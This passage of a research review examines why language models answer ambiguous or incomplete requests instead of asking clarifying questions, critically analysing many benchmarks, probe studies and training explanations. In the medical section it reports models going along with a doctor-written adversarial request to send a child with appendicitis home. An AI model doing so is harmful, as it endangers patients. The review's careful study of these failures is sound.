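The labels are also shaky for such a rare act. Three of the researchers labelled 108 messages by hand to check GPT-4o-mini, and only seven of those were clarifications. Its F1 score for clarifications was 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1 that drops with missed cases and false alarms. The researchers' own early disagreements were mostly about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled one in a hundred other messages as a clarification, those errors would account for about half of a 2% rate.

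Users' later responses are better evidence of a problem. They corrected the assistant in 18% of their turns when it was a model and 3% when it was a person. On WildChat, 10.7% of returning users' sessions began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. Corrections also came in runs, although hard requests would produce such runs whatever the assistant did. The chance that a user's turn signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a WildChat conversation and 30% right after another such turn. Models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. This fits Srikanth and colleagues' finding that models cover more readings of a question than people do.

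Shaikh and colleagues also counted follow-ups, which build on something already understood. Users of the two chatbots made 15.6 times as many as the models did, while in MultiWOZ users made only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. But their example of a follow-up is a user who gets a story and asks for a longer one. Users have far more reasons than assistants to make that kind of request, so the gap is weak evidence about premature closure.

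### RIFTS: a benchmark from the logs

Shaikh and colleagues also turned WildChat into RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 tasks. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from a user's message alone what the user would do after the reply. They kept the messages for which the model was correct and most confident.

| What the user is likely to do next | Sample message | Reply that counts as correct |
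|---|---|---|
| Correct the assistant | "I need to remove a heart" | A clarifying question |
| Clarify something | "What causes tailbone pain?" | A clarifying question |
| Build on the reply | A request for a heading for a digital marketing agency | A follow-up question |
| None of these | A request to convert one data type to another in the programming language Rust | Neither kind of question |

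The seven models tested date from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On average, they handled 96% of the last group correctly and about 2% of the rest. The highest score in any group that called for a question was o3-mini's 8%, on messages like the one about the tailbone.

The models averaged 23% overall, below the 33% that Shaikh and colleagues give for random choice. A more informative comparison is with a model that never asks anything, which would score almost the same, 24%, because 139 of the 578 tasks in the test set call for no question.

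The models hardly ever asked by default. Whether they should have asked 98% of the time is less clear, because the benchmark defines a correct reply using a forecast of the user's behaviour. Overall, the forecasts were only modestly better than chance (0.61, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1), although keeping the confident and correct ones will have helped. A user who adds something after an answer may also have been better off getting the answer first. For example, a short list of common causes is immediately useful to someone asking about tailbone pain. In another task, the user asks for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion, and the missing information is recent news that the user may not have.

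The models could ask questions when told to. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54% when the researchers added an instruction to ask a question wherever the forecasts called for one.

### Telling the model that it may ask

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) told the model to answer clear requests and ask about unclear ones, and to begin with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". This tests how well a model judges when to ask, but not what it would do if the prompt hadn't mentioned asking.

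One benchmark starts with 1,020 ambiguous requests, most of them written by language models, and extends each into six dialogues with different simulated users, for 6,120 dialogues in all. One request is "Can you plan a 3-day trip for me?" The scripted assistant asks about the destination, dates and budget. A precise user then names Kyoto, three dates in March and a budget of $800. A vague user says "Somewhere in Japan in early spring." A third refuses to choose and says that anything is fine. The model being tested should then answer the precise user and the one who refuses to choose, but ask the vague user again. It should also ask again if a user goes off topic, contradicts themselves or gets a fact wrong.

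Luo and colleagues conclude that the ten models they tested consistently ask too little. On the first message, where the correct choice was always to ask, the models answered 23% of the time on average. The rate was 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-4.1, 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a clarifying question in response to about 98% of requests with an unclear goal, such as "Help me write a report", but only 27% of those with an unclear scope, such as "Tell me about quantum computing." Answering the second kind with a short overview seems reasonable, since the user can easily ask for more detail.

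The second decision, after the user has replied to the first question, doesn't fit the conclusion well. Averaging the published scores over the user types gives these error rates:

| Model | Answered when it should have asked again | Asked again when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 45% |
| o3 | 32% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% | 15% |
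| All ten models | 22% | 45% |

Only the smallest Qwen model tended to answer regardless of whether it should have asked first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made the opposite mistake, asking when they should have answered. Gemini asked another question of 86% of the users who had just refused to answer one.

Luo and colleagues also report that models get worse as a dialogue goes on, but this may be mostly a result of how the scores were calculated. The scores seem to be cumulative, so that a model gets credit at the second turn only if it was also right at the first. GPT-4.1 made the right first decision 77.7% of the time and the right second decision 72.1% of the time. The product of these rates is 56%, close to its reported second-turn score of 56.9%. The other nine models fit the same pattern. Cumulative scores would fall even if a model were equally good at every decision,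 because getting two or three right in a row is harder than getting one right.

Telling models to ask for clarification doesn't always have much effect. In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, on 666 tasks in which an assistant answers from a set of documents. Some tasks end with an underspecified question, such as one about an American fast food chain that the user doesn't name. The prompt told models to say when they needed clarification, but they still did consistently badly on these tasks, usually choosing a plausible reading of the question and answering that.

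The difference between the two prompts could explain this. Luo and colleagues made the model state its choice in the first few words of every reply. Rosenthal and colleagues used a prompt that was mainly about answering from the documents and mentioned clarification in its last sentence. They then supplied passages with plenty of material for an answer.

### Removing something from a question

A test can also remove information from a question with a known answer, so that it is clear what is missing. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 142 factual questions. One question asked which tribe Geronimo led, and its shortened version was "Of which tribe was this chief?", with no earlier text identifying the chief.

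All five models in the study were open-weight: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B. They answered 66% of the shortened questions, and asked for clarification or declined to answer on the other 34%. The share they didn't answer varied little between models, from 32% to 36%. The models stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers, so users would have had little warning that a model was guessing.

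Each question came in a full and a shortened version, so Sadi and colleagues could separate the effect of the missing information from the difficulty of the question. In 469 cases a model answered both versions. In 97 of these it got the full version right and the shortened one wrong, and in 20 it did the reverse. Across all answers, 52% were wrong for shortened questions and 39% for full ones. Nearly half the answers to shortened questions were still right, partly because some of those questions still revealed a lot, and for those an answer may have been the better reply. The models were also told to answer "accurately and concisely" and did little or no reasoning first, so the 34% may be lower than under other conditions.

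The study also shows that scorers can easily miss clarifying questions. Two of the researchers rated the replies, and a later check found that they had marked many requests for missing information as wrong answers. The check moved 238 replies to the shortened questions into the category for asking or declining. Those are nearly all the replies now in that category, so without the check the models would have seemed almost never to ask.

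### Medical questions

Handler and colleagues measured premature closure in five models between November 2025 and April 2026, using both multiple-choice and open questions. The table gives the share of replies they counted as premature.

| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 68% | 21% | 74% |
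| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 82% | 25% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 73% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 53% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 74% | 45% | 91% |

The first two columns come from medical exam questions. The researchers took 500 from MedQA, which draws on American licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools, and removed the correct option from half the questions in each set. The patient's details were left intact, and a model could choose one of the remaining options or abstain, but it couldn't ask anything. These figures therefore measure a model's reluctance to reject a faulty question rather than its failure to ask for something only the user knows.

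In the other two tests, models wrote their replies freely and could ask questions, refuse or send the patient to hospital. But their instructions were to give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", and the word "direct" may have discouraged them from asking.

HealthBench consists of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The average rate of premature closure over the 861 questions used was 30%. In 250 of those questions, the user had given enough information, so a direct answer was correct. The rate for the other 611 is about 42%.

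In 181 cases, doctors thought more context was needed but saw no sign of danger. These cases were the closest to an ordinary underspecified request, and the rates ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1, averaging 81%. On the 180 underspecified questions that might have been urgent, where the correct reply was to escalate, the rates ranged from 5% to 36%.

The 81% figure is the study's strongest evidence that models answer when they should ask, but it counts any answer a model gave without seeking clarification. When one patient described recurrent hand tremors with little context, Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave some interim advice before recommending a follow-up appointment. The reply scored only 0.08 out of 1 on the doctors' criteria, though it was closer to an answer covering several possibilities than to a single confident diagnosis.

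Doctors wrote the 191 adversarial queries, where the average was 78%, to lure a model into bad advice, so most of them don't test whether it asks when it should. One describes a five-year-old with the classic signs of appendicitis and tells the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 both went along with the plan. They should have objected, and they didn't need to ask a clarifying question first, because the message already showed that the plan was dangerous.

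The models' rankings also differ between tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the adversarial ones, so the four columns shouldn't be read as measures of a single tendency. GPT-5.4 was the main judge of the open replies, including its own, and it had the lowest rate on HealthBench. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well (a kappa of 0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

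A safety prompt that encouraged models to admit uncertainty lowered the HealthBench rates by 4 to 8 percentage points. On the exam questions, requiring models to abstain unless highly confident reduced the average from about 70% to 48%.

### Making questions cost something

Most of these tests would give a good score to a model that asked about everything unclear, however tiresome it was. Ta and colleagues designed RegretBench to count that cost. Each item has a request with several possible meanings and a simulated user who has one of them in mind. For "Where is the City-County Building?", the user might mean the one in Salt Lake City. The model can ask up to five questions before it has to answer. Its score for the dialogue is

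R = U − C − P

where U is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 if it doesn't, C is a charge for every token the assistant produces, and P is the total of penalties for things such as irrelevant questions or asking again after the meaning is clear. There is no fixed charge per question, so one long question can cost more than two short ones.

Regret is the difference between this score and the score of a reference strategy that knows the possible meanings. Ta and colleagues then rescale regret so that 0 matches the reference and 1 matches the best a model could do by answering immediately.

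| Model | Right meaning | Questions per dialogue | Rescaled regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (reasoning on) | 73% | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.002 | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 8.75 |

K2-V2 almost never asked a question and got the meaning wrong most of the time. K2Think V2 asked roughly four questions but was still less accurate than GPT-4.1, which asked roughly one. K2Think V2's very poor regret score has more to do with length than with the number of questions. It asked three times as many questions as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its token penalty was 33 times higher.

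Most of the other models asked about one question per dialogue, which seems to conflict with the rates near 2% in RIFTS. The choice of items explains part of the difference. Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose ambiguity a reader could see from the wording, such as one about the cast of *Red Dust*, a title that several films share. They dropped questions with one dominant reading, such as what Neymar is known for. Their sample prompts also have the model mark each message as a question or an answer, so asking is always an explicit option. Under those conditions the typical model does ask, and much of the difference between models is in whether they ask a useful question and then stop asking.

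### Results for frontier models in 2026

Dutta and colleagues published a test in November 2026 that compares a model's default behaviour with what it does when told to ask. They used ambiguous questions from AmbigQA along with requests for database queries and charts. If a user asks for a list of senior employees, for example, seniority could mean age, rank or years since joining. A simulated user with one set of preferences reveals a preference when the model asks about it, or corrects the model when it guesses wrong.

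Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, the smaller Phi-4 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 all tended to answer in the first turn when given no hint that the requests were ambiguous. On AmbigQA questions, Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation and GPT-5.4 made 0.81. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) likewise found that models typically answered more than 95% of questions, ambiguous or not. Dutta and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity.

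| GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA questions | No instruction | Told to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 |
| Irrelevant questions per conversation (later ones weigh more) | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Average length of conversation | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Correct final answers | 63% | 60% |
| Conversations with none of these three faults | 32% | 25% |

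The instruction replaced one fault with another, and the final answers got slightly worse. It worked better for charts, where the share of conversations without a fault rose from 20% to 30%.

Dutta and colleagues chose their simulated users in a way that makes guessing look worse than it would be in practice. They ran every question once for each of its readings, so an unusual reading counted as much as the obvious one. With 3.2 readings per question, a model that always answered immediately and knew the facts would match the user's meaning about 31% of the time, and the two frontier models had fault-free conversations 31% and 32% of the time. Real users probably cluster around the likeliest reading, which raises p in the loss rule and makes a direct answer correct more often. RegretBench also gives every meaning equal weight. Both tests can show that a model guesses, but they can't measure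 how often its guesses would disappoint real people.

Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, differ more from one another in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on three models that each ran 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task and Claude's 50%, after they had done a lot of work on their own assumptions. A session without a question is not always a failure, because some tasks have gaps that an agent can get past without help.

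*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures task success instead of the number of questions. Its tasks come from programming and database benchmarks, with several necessary details removed, made ambiguous or contradicted. Given complete information, frontier models solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask a human for the details, they solved 4% to 24%. This drop combines several kinds of failure, because an agent could ask nothing, ask about the wrong thing or find only some of the gaps.

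Newer models ask clarifying questions in some published examples but not in others. In one run from *AM-Bench* (2026), researchers removed parts of a task about filtering bank transactions, and GPT-Sol asked which company to look for, where to save the output and in what format. In a case from *SWE-Journey* (2026), a forum administrator with no coding background wanted file uploads repaired. GPT-5.6 Sol started on the right approach, but vague follow-up messages led it away from the required interfaces, while Claude Opus 5 asked a clarifying question and kept to them.

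## Noticing missing information and answering anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. An assistant that names a dose anyway may not have noticed that the weight was missing, or may have noticed and assumed one. In the first case it needs to get better at checking requests, and in the second it needs to learn to stop and ask.

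Both failures happen. Much of the evidence comes from tests of abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. A model can abstain by asking a clarifying question, saying "I don't know" or pointing out what is missing.

### Asking models whether a question is ambiguous

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie gave ten models the same 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. They checked the accuracy of each model's answers and used another model to sort the responses by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In a separate prompt, they asked the ten models whether each question was ambiguous.

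Eight of the ten models labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. But when asked to answer those questions, the models requested clarification only 1.2% of the time on average, and the highest rate was 4.9%, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt cut the average to 0.4%. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. They suggest that training rewards models for hiding it, but they didn't test this explanation.

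The recognition is weaker than it looks, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |
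| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Average of all ten | 62% | 49% | 1.2% |

A model that said "ambiguous" at random 62% of the time would match the average in the first column. The difference between the first two columns is a better measure of recognition, and it averages only 12 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 14B could barely tell the two kinds of question apart. GPT-4o called 65% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, though annotators had worded them to have just one reading. The prompt may have encouraged this, since its definition of ambiguous questions included those that could refer to different time periods or contexts.

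The results with Wikipedia passages support Su and Cardie's conclusion better. The average difference between the two columns rose from 12 points to 21, so the models' judgements improved while their clarifying questions became rarer. (Some of the improvement may come from AmbigQA itself, which counts a question as clear if the retrieved passages leave it with one reading.)

The ten models are also old, with none newer than GPT-4.1, and the prompt told them to answer. Replies that covered more than one reading of a question had no separate category, so giving the release dates of two films with the same title counted as an answer, just as giving one date did. We therefore can't tell from the 95% answer rate how often the models settled on a single reading.

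Whether a model can notice an ambiguity depends partly on what it knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the readings a question permits from those available to a particular model. If a model knows of only one film called *Red Dust*, it will find only one reading of a question about the cast, even if told to look for ambiguity. Models also look for some kinds of ambiguity more than others. When the models in Su and Cardie's study correctly called a question ambiguous, they pointed to shared names more often than people did, and less often to unclear scope, such as whether a question about fighting in the First World War meant the whole war or one battle.

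### Looking for the signal inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of asking it what it has noticed. For *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) wrote 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one fact at a time, and marked the point at which the facts became sufficient. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations at the end of the prompt to estimate the probability that information is still missing. If the estimate reached 0.5, the software instructed the model to ask a clarifying question, and a simulated user answered it.

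In one conversation about a muffin sale, the user began with "I made 6 trays of them." The probe estimated a 0.995 probability that information was missing, so the model, Qwen3.5-9B, asked how many muffins were on each tray. The user said 12. At the next turn the estimate was 0.79, and the model asked the price, which was $2. The estimate then fell to 0.35, below the threshold, and the model gave a total of $144. The user then mentioned setting aside a quarter of the muffins to donate, and the model corrected the total to $108.

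Across four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the probe reduced the rate of premature answers from 92–99% to 23–69%. Of the remaining premature answers, 68% to 100% came on turns where the probe had not fired. Much of this pattern follows from the design, so it is weaker evidence that detection fails than it looks. Whenever the probe fired, the software told the model to ask, so few premature answers could happen on those turns.

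The probe did not flag 10% to 32% of the turns with missing information. Even a classifier built to find the signal therefore missed it fairly often, which gives some support to the view that models fail to detect gaps. But the probe also caught most of the turns on which the models would have answered too early on their own.

A classifier given only the user's words did almost as well as the probe, scoring 0.91 against about 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe may therefore have picked up on wording that the model never used in deciding how to reply, so its score doesn't show that the models had noticed the gap on those turns. To find out, Kamiński and colleagues would have had to change the activations and see whether the model asked more or fewer questions, which they didn't do.

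Probes trained on single questions, such as maths problems with a number missing, classified the information in conversations as sufficient one or two turns too soon on average, and too early in 74% to 98% of cases. A signal in a model's activations that distinguishes complete maths problems from incomplete ones may therefore not show whether a user is still explaining a task.

Better detection would have improved the final results only slightly. When the software used the true labels instead of the probe, the share of tasks completed correctly rose by at most eight percentage points. For Qwen3.5-9B, that share was still lower than with no intervention (72% versus 76%). Models often corrected an early answer once the missing fact arrived, as in the muffin conversation. They also didn't always make good use of the replies to their questions.

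### What reasoning models write before they answer

Reasoning models write out their working before giving a final answer, so researchers can check whether the working mentions missing information. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two models maths, science, history and medical questions that lacked essential information. They used a language model to judge whether the reasoning recognised the problem and whether the final answer abstained. They then repeated the test with an instruction to check first that all the necessary information was there. The table divides the questions by outcome, using their published rates.

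| Outcome | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | The same, told to check | Qwen3-30B Thinking | The same, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't mention the gap, and answered | 54.7% | 43.5% | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Mentioned the gap, and answered anyway | 26.7% | 3.8% | 31.8% | 7.0% |
| Abstained | 18.6% | 52.7% | 21.1% | 65.8% |

Without the instruction, about two-thirds of DeepSeek's answers and three-fifths of Qwen's didn't mention the missing information. In the rest, the model wrote that something was missing and then answered anyway. Both explanations are therefore partly right, though failure to notice was more common for these models.

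The instruction nearly eliminated cases in which DeepSeek mentioned the gap and answered anyway, but DeepSeek still missed the gap in 43.5% of cases, down from 54.7%. This suggests that answering after noticing a gap is mostly a default that a prompt can change, while failing to notice is harder to fix. Gu and colleagues also trained the models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. After that, the models almost always abstained when they noticed a gap, but Qwen still missed the gap in 27% of the questions.

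These rates depend on treating the written reasoning as a record of what the model noticed. A model could notice that information is missing without writing about it, in which case the table overstates how often models fail to notice.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, tested whether models ask for what is missing, rather than whether they abstain. They took complete maths problems and removed either a fact or the question itself. One problem gave a bicycle's speed as 20 feet per minute and asked for it in inches per second. One version omitted the speed, and the other omitted the question, leaving only "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute."

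They gave 1,311 such problems to five reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7. When the prompt contained only the problem, the models asked for the missing information on average in about 26% of cases where a fact was missing and 16% of cases where the question itself was missing. When the prompt told them to ask if they needed to, both rates rose to about half. None of the models asked for more information on more than 9% of the complete problems, so a general habit of calling things unclear can't explain the extra questions here, though it might in Su and Cardie's test.

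Huang and colleagues could read the reasoning of only two models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus. In 19% to 28% of the cases where these models failed to ask for a missing fact, they had recognised in their reasoning that they needed to ask. In one case, the model wrote "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer" and drafted a question, but it still answered in its final reply. In 74% to 81% of the failures, the reasoning included an attempt to deal with the gap, for example by assuming a value.

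Huang and colleagues treat these attempts as a sign that the model had noticed the gap, and conclude that models lack the ability to ask rather than the ability to notice. That conclusion depends on what counts as noticing. The models noticed in about a quarter of the failures if noticing means recognising that the user needs to supply something, and in about three-quarters if making an assumption is enough. When the question itself was missing, the models recognised a need to ask in their reasoning in 1% to 5% of failures, but made up a question to answer in about 95% or more.

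In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five smaller reasoning models unanswerable maths problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models often failed to abstain. Some invented a fact, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and others repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens. When interrupted while working, many could correctly explain why the problem had no answer.

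But asking for that explanation revealed to the model that the problem was unanswerable, so a correct reply doesn't show that the model had already worked this out. Liu and colleagues also asked the models just for an answer at each interruption. In more than half of the cases that had run out of tokens, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these points. This request didn't reveal that the problem was unanswerable, but repeated interruptions gave the model several chances to say "I don't know".

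### How training on checkable tasks discourages questions

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where the problems are normally complete and nobody replies to a question. One common method, group relative policy optimization, samples several replies to the same problem and gives each an advantage, which determines whether training makes that reply more or less likely:

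A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the reply's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose a model produces eight replies, of which four are right, three are wrong and one asks for more information. Right answers get a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, so μ and σ are both 0.5. The right answers have an advantage of +1. The question has an advantage of −1, exactly the same as a wrong answer.

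This is reasonable for a complete problem, because the question was unnecessary. But training includes no incomplete problems where asking would earn a reward, so the model can learn that asking is always a mistake.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of the unanswerable problems in one test set. After training on solvable problems alone, it did so for 8%. When Song and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the rate after training was 85%.

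The model could therefore learn to abstain, and what it learned depended on which problems the training included. The change also carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are, and the model abstained on 99% of them instead of 9%. However, its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 90% to 85%. The tests included no answerable factual questions, so the model may have begun declining some that it could have answered.

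Comparisons of finished models give similar results. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were based on. Their developers had fine-tuned both on reasoning written by other models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A better test used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The stage with checkable rewards reduced abstention. Training as a whole increased it for several kinds of question, but not for those with missing context.

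*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models, after telling them that information might be missing. The gap between how well the models answered and how well they abstained was larger in the reasoning versions. When the reasoning models identified missing information, they did so within about the first quarter of their reasoning, and much of the rest may have been unnecessary. People given similar problems spent about as long on the unanswerable ones as on the answerable ones.

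Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, one on final replies only and the other on the reasoning as well. On the easier problems with a missing fact, the copy trained on replies alone asked for the fact 78% of the time, compared with 57% for the copy trained to reason first. The replies-only copy also asked unnecessary questions more often, but only by about three percentage points.

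Training on checkable tasks can't fully explain why models answer instead of asking for missing information. The models in Su and Cardie's study weren't reasoning models, and they hardly ever asked. Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 was also answering underspecified requests directly in 2024, before reasoning models were common. This training could have strengthened the tendency, but something else must have produced it.

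### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models, including older ones, guess because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know" or a request for clarification. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, but could still give more to a fair answer containing errors.

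This scoring penalizes a question as much as a wrong answer, so c equals r in the loss rule. The cut-off 1 − c/r is then zero, and the model should answer however unsure it is.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

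p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, for instance, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know.

The argument is mainly about factual errors and fits ambiguous requests less well. A model may know the highest-paid player in every sport and still not know which sport the user means. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their definition of an error doesn't cover such a reply, because nothing in the prompt or the reply shows that it is wrong. Their reasoning about scores still applies if a test accepts only one interpretation as correct, because guessing then scores better than asking.

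On the conversational account, by contrast, the reward for answering comes from raters who compare chat replies, not from scoring rules.

Song and colleagues' experiment shows that scoring alone can make "I don't know" much rarer, even with no rater comparing replies and no user taking part. But it doesn't establish why ordinary chat models tend not to ask for missing information, since their developers also trained them on example conversations and preference data.

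To separate the two causes, researchers could train two versions of the same model, changing one source of reward in each. The first would get credit for justified questions on checkable tasks, with the preference data unchanged. The second would keep the original scoring, but raters would judge a clarifying question only after seeing the exchange that follows it. Clarifying questions should increase more in the first version if scoring rules are the main cause, and more in the second if conversational pressure is.

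An easier experiment would compare clarifying questions with admissions of ignorance. Tests scored only as right or wrong give no credit for either, so on Kalai and colleagues' account, training on such tests should suppress both. A rater who sees only the next reply misses the later benefit of a question, whereas an admission of ignorance has no later benefit. If preference optimisation made questions rarer but left admissions of ignorance as common as before, right-or-wrong scoring would be a poor explanation for the drop in questions.

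## Whether raters mark down questions back to the user

The last step of the conversational explanation depends on the claim that raters who see only the next reply prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question, even when the question would have served the user better, because its benefit hasn't appeared yet.

In an example from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a rater must decide which of two replies is more helpful to a user who asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One reply says that humans have put mayonnaise, mustard and other condiments in beef patties. The other asks whether the user wants something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The rater chose the first. One odd choice doesn't show how raters behave in general, but this rater could not see how the user would have answered the second reply or what the assistant would have done next.

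### One request, two readings

Suppose 60% of people who ask about the highest-paid football player mean American football and 40% mean soccer, and the assistant knows both answers. It can name Joe Burrow or ask which sport the user means. A single-turn label is a preference given after seeing only that reply. A double-turn label is given after the user has answered the clarifying question and seen the assistant's next reply.

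| What the rater sees | Direct answer | Clarifying question | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next reply, without knowing which sport the user meant | Looks complete | Contains no answer | Answer preferred |
| The next reply, with the rater's own sport in mind | Right for 60% of raters | Contains no answer | Answer preferred by at least 60% |
| The whole exchange | Right for 60% of users | Right for all users | Question preferred |

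With single-turn labels, raters can't see that the answer may be wrong for this user, or that the question would have led to a right one. Telling raters which sport the user meant shows them the wrong guess, but not what the question leads to. Double-turn labels show them both the wrong guess and the answer that follows the question.

They can also encourage over-asking if only the correctness of the final answer counts. When 90% of users mean American football, asking still produces more right answers than guessing (100% against 90%), so the question gets the better label. But with the losses used earlier (0.5 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.1 for being asked), answering is better under the loss rule.

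Having users weigh those losses themselves doesn't necessarily fix the labels. In the 60/40 example, each American football fan loses 0.1 by being asked, and each soccer fan saves 0.4. If everyone votes for the reply that suits them better, the direct answer wins 60 to 40, although its average loss is 0.2 and the question's is 0.1. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, point out that the standard way of fitting a reward model corresponds to an election method called the Borda rule. With two candidates, this rule picks the one with more votes, however little its supporters gain. The alternative they discuss, expected utility, averages each reply's value across the possible contexts, and here it would favour the question.

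Preference data can therefore count against clarifying questions in at least two ways, only one of which depends on raters not seeing how the conversation continues.

### Grounding acts before and after preference training

The main evidence that preference optimisation affects questions comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, one-to-one English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message the supporter, teacher or persuader had written, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both versions.

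| Share of messages | Clarifications, people | Clarifications, GPT-3.5 | Follow-up questions, people | Follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English lessons | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

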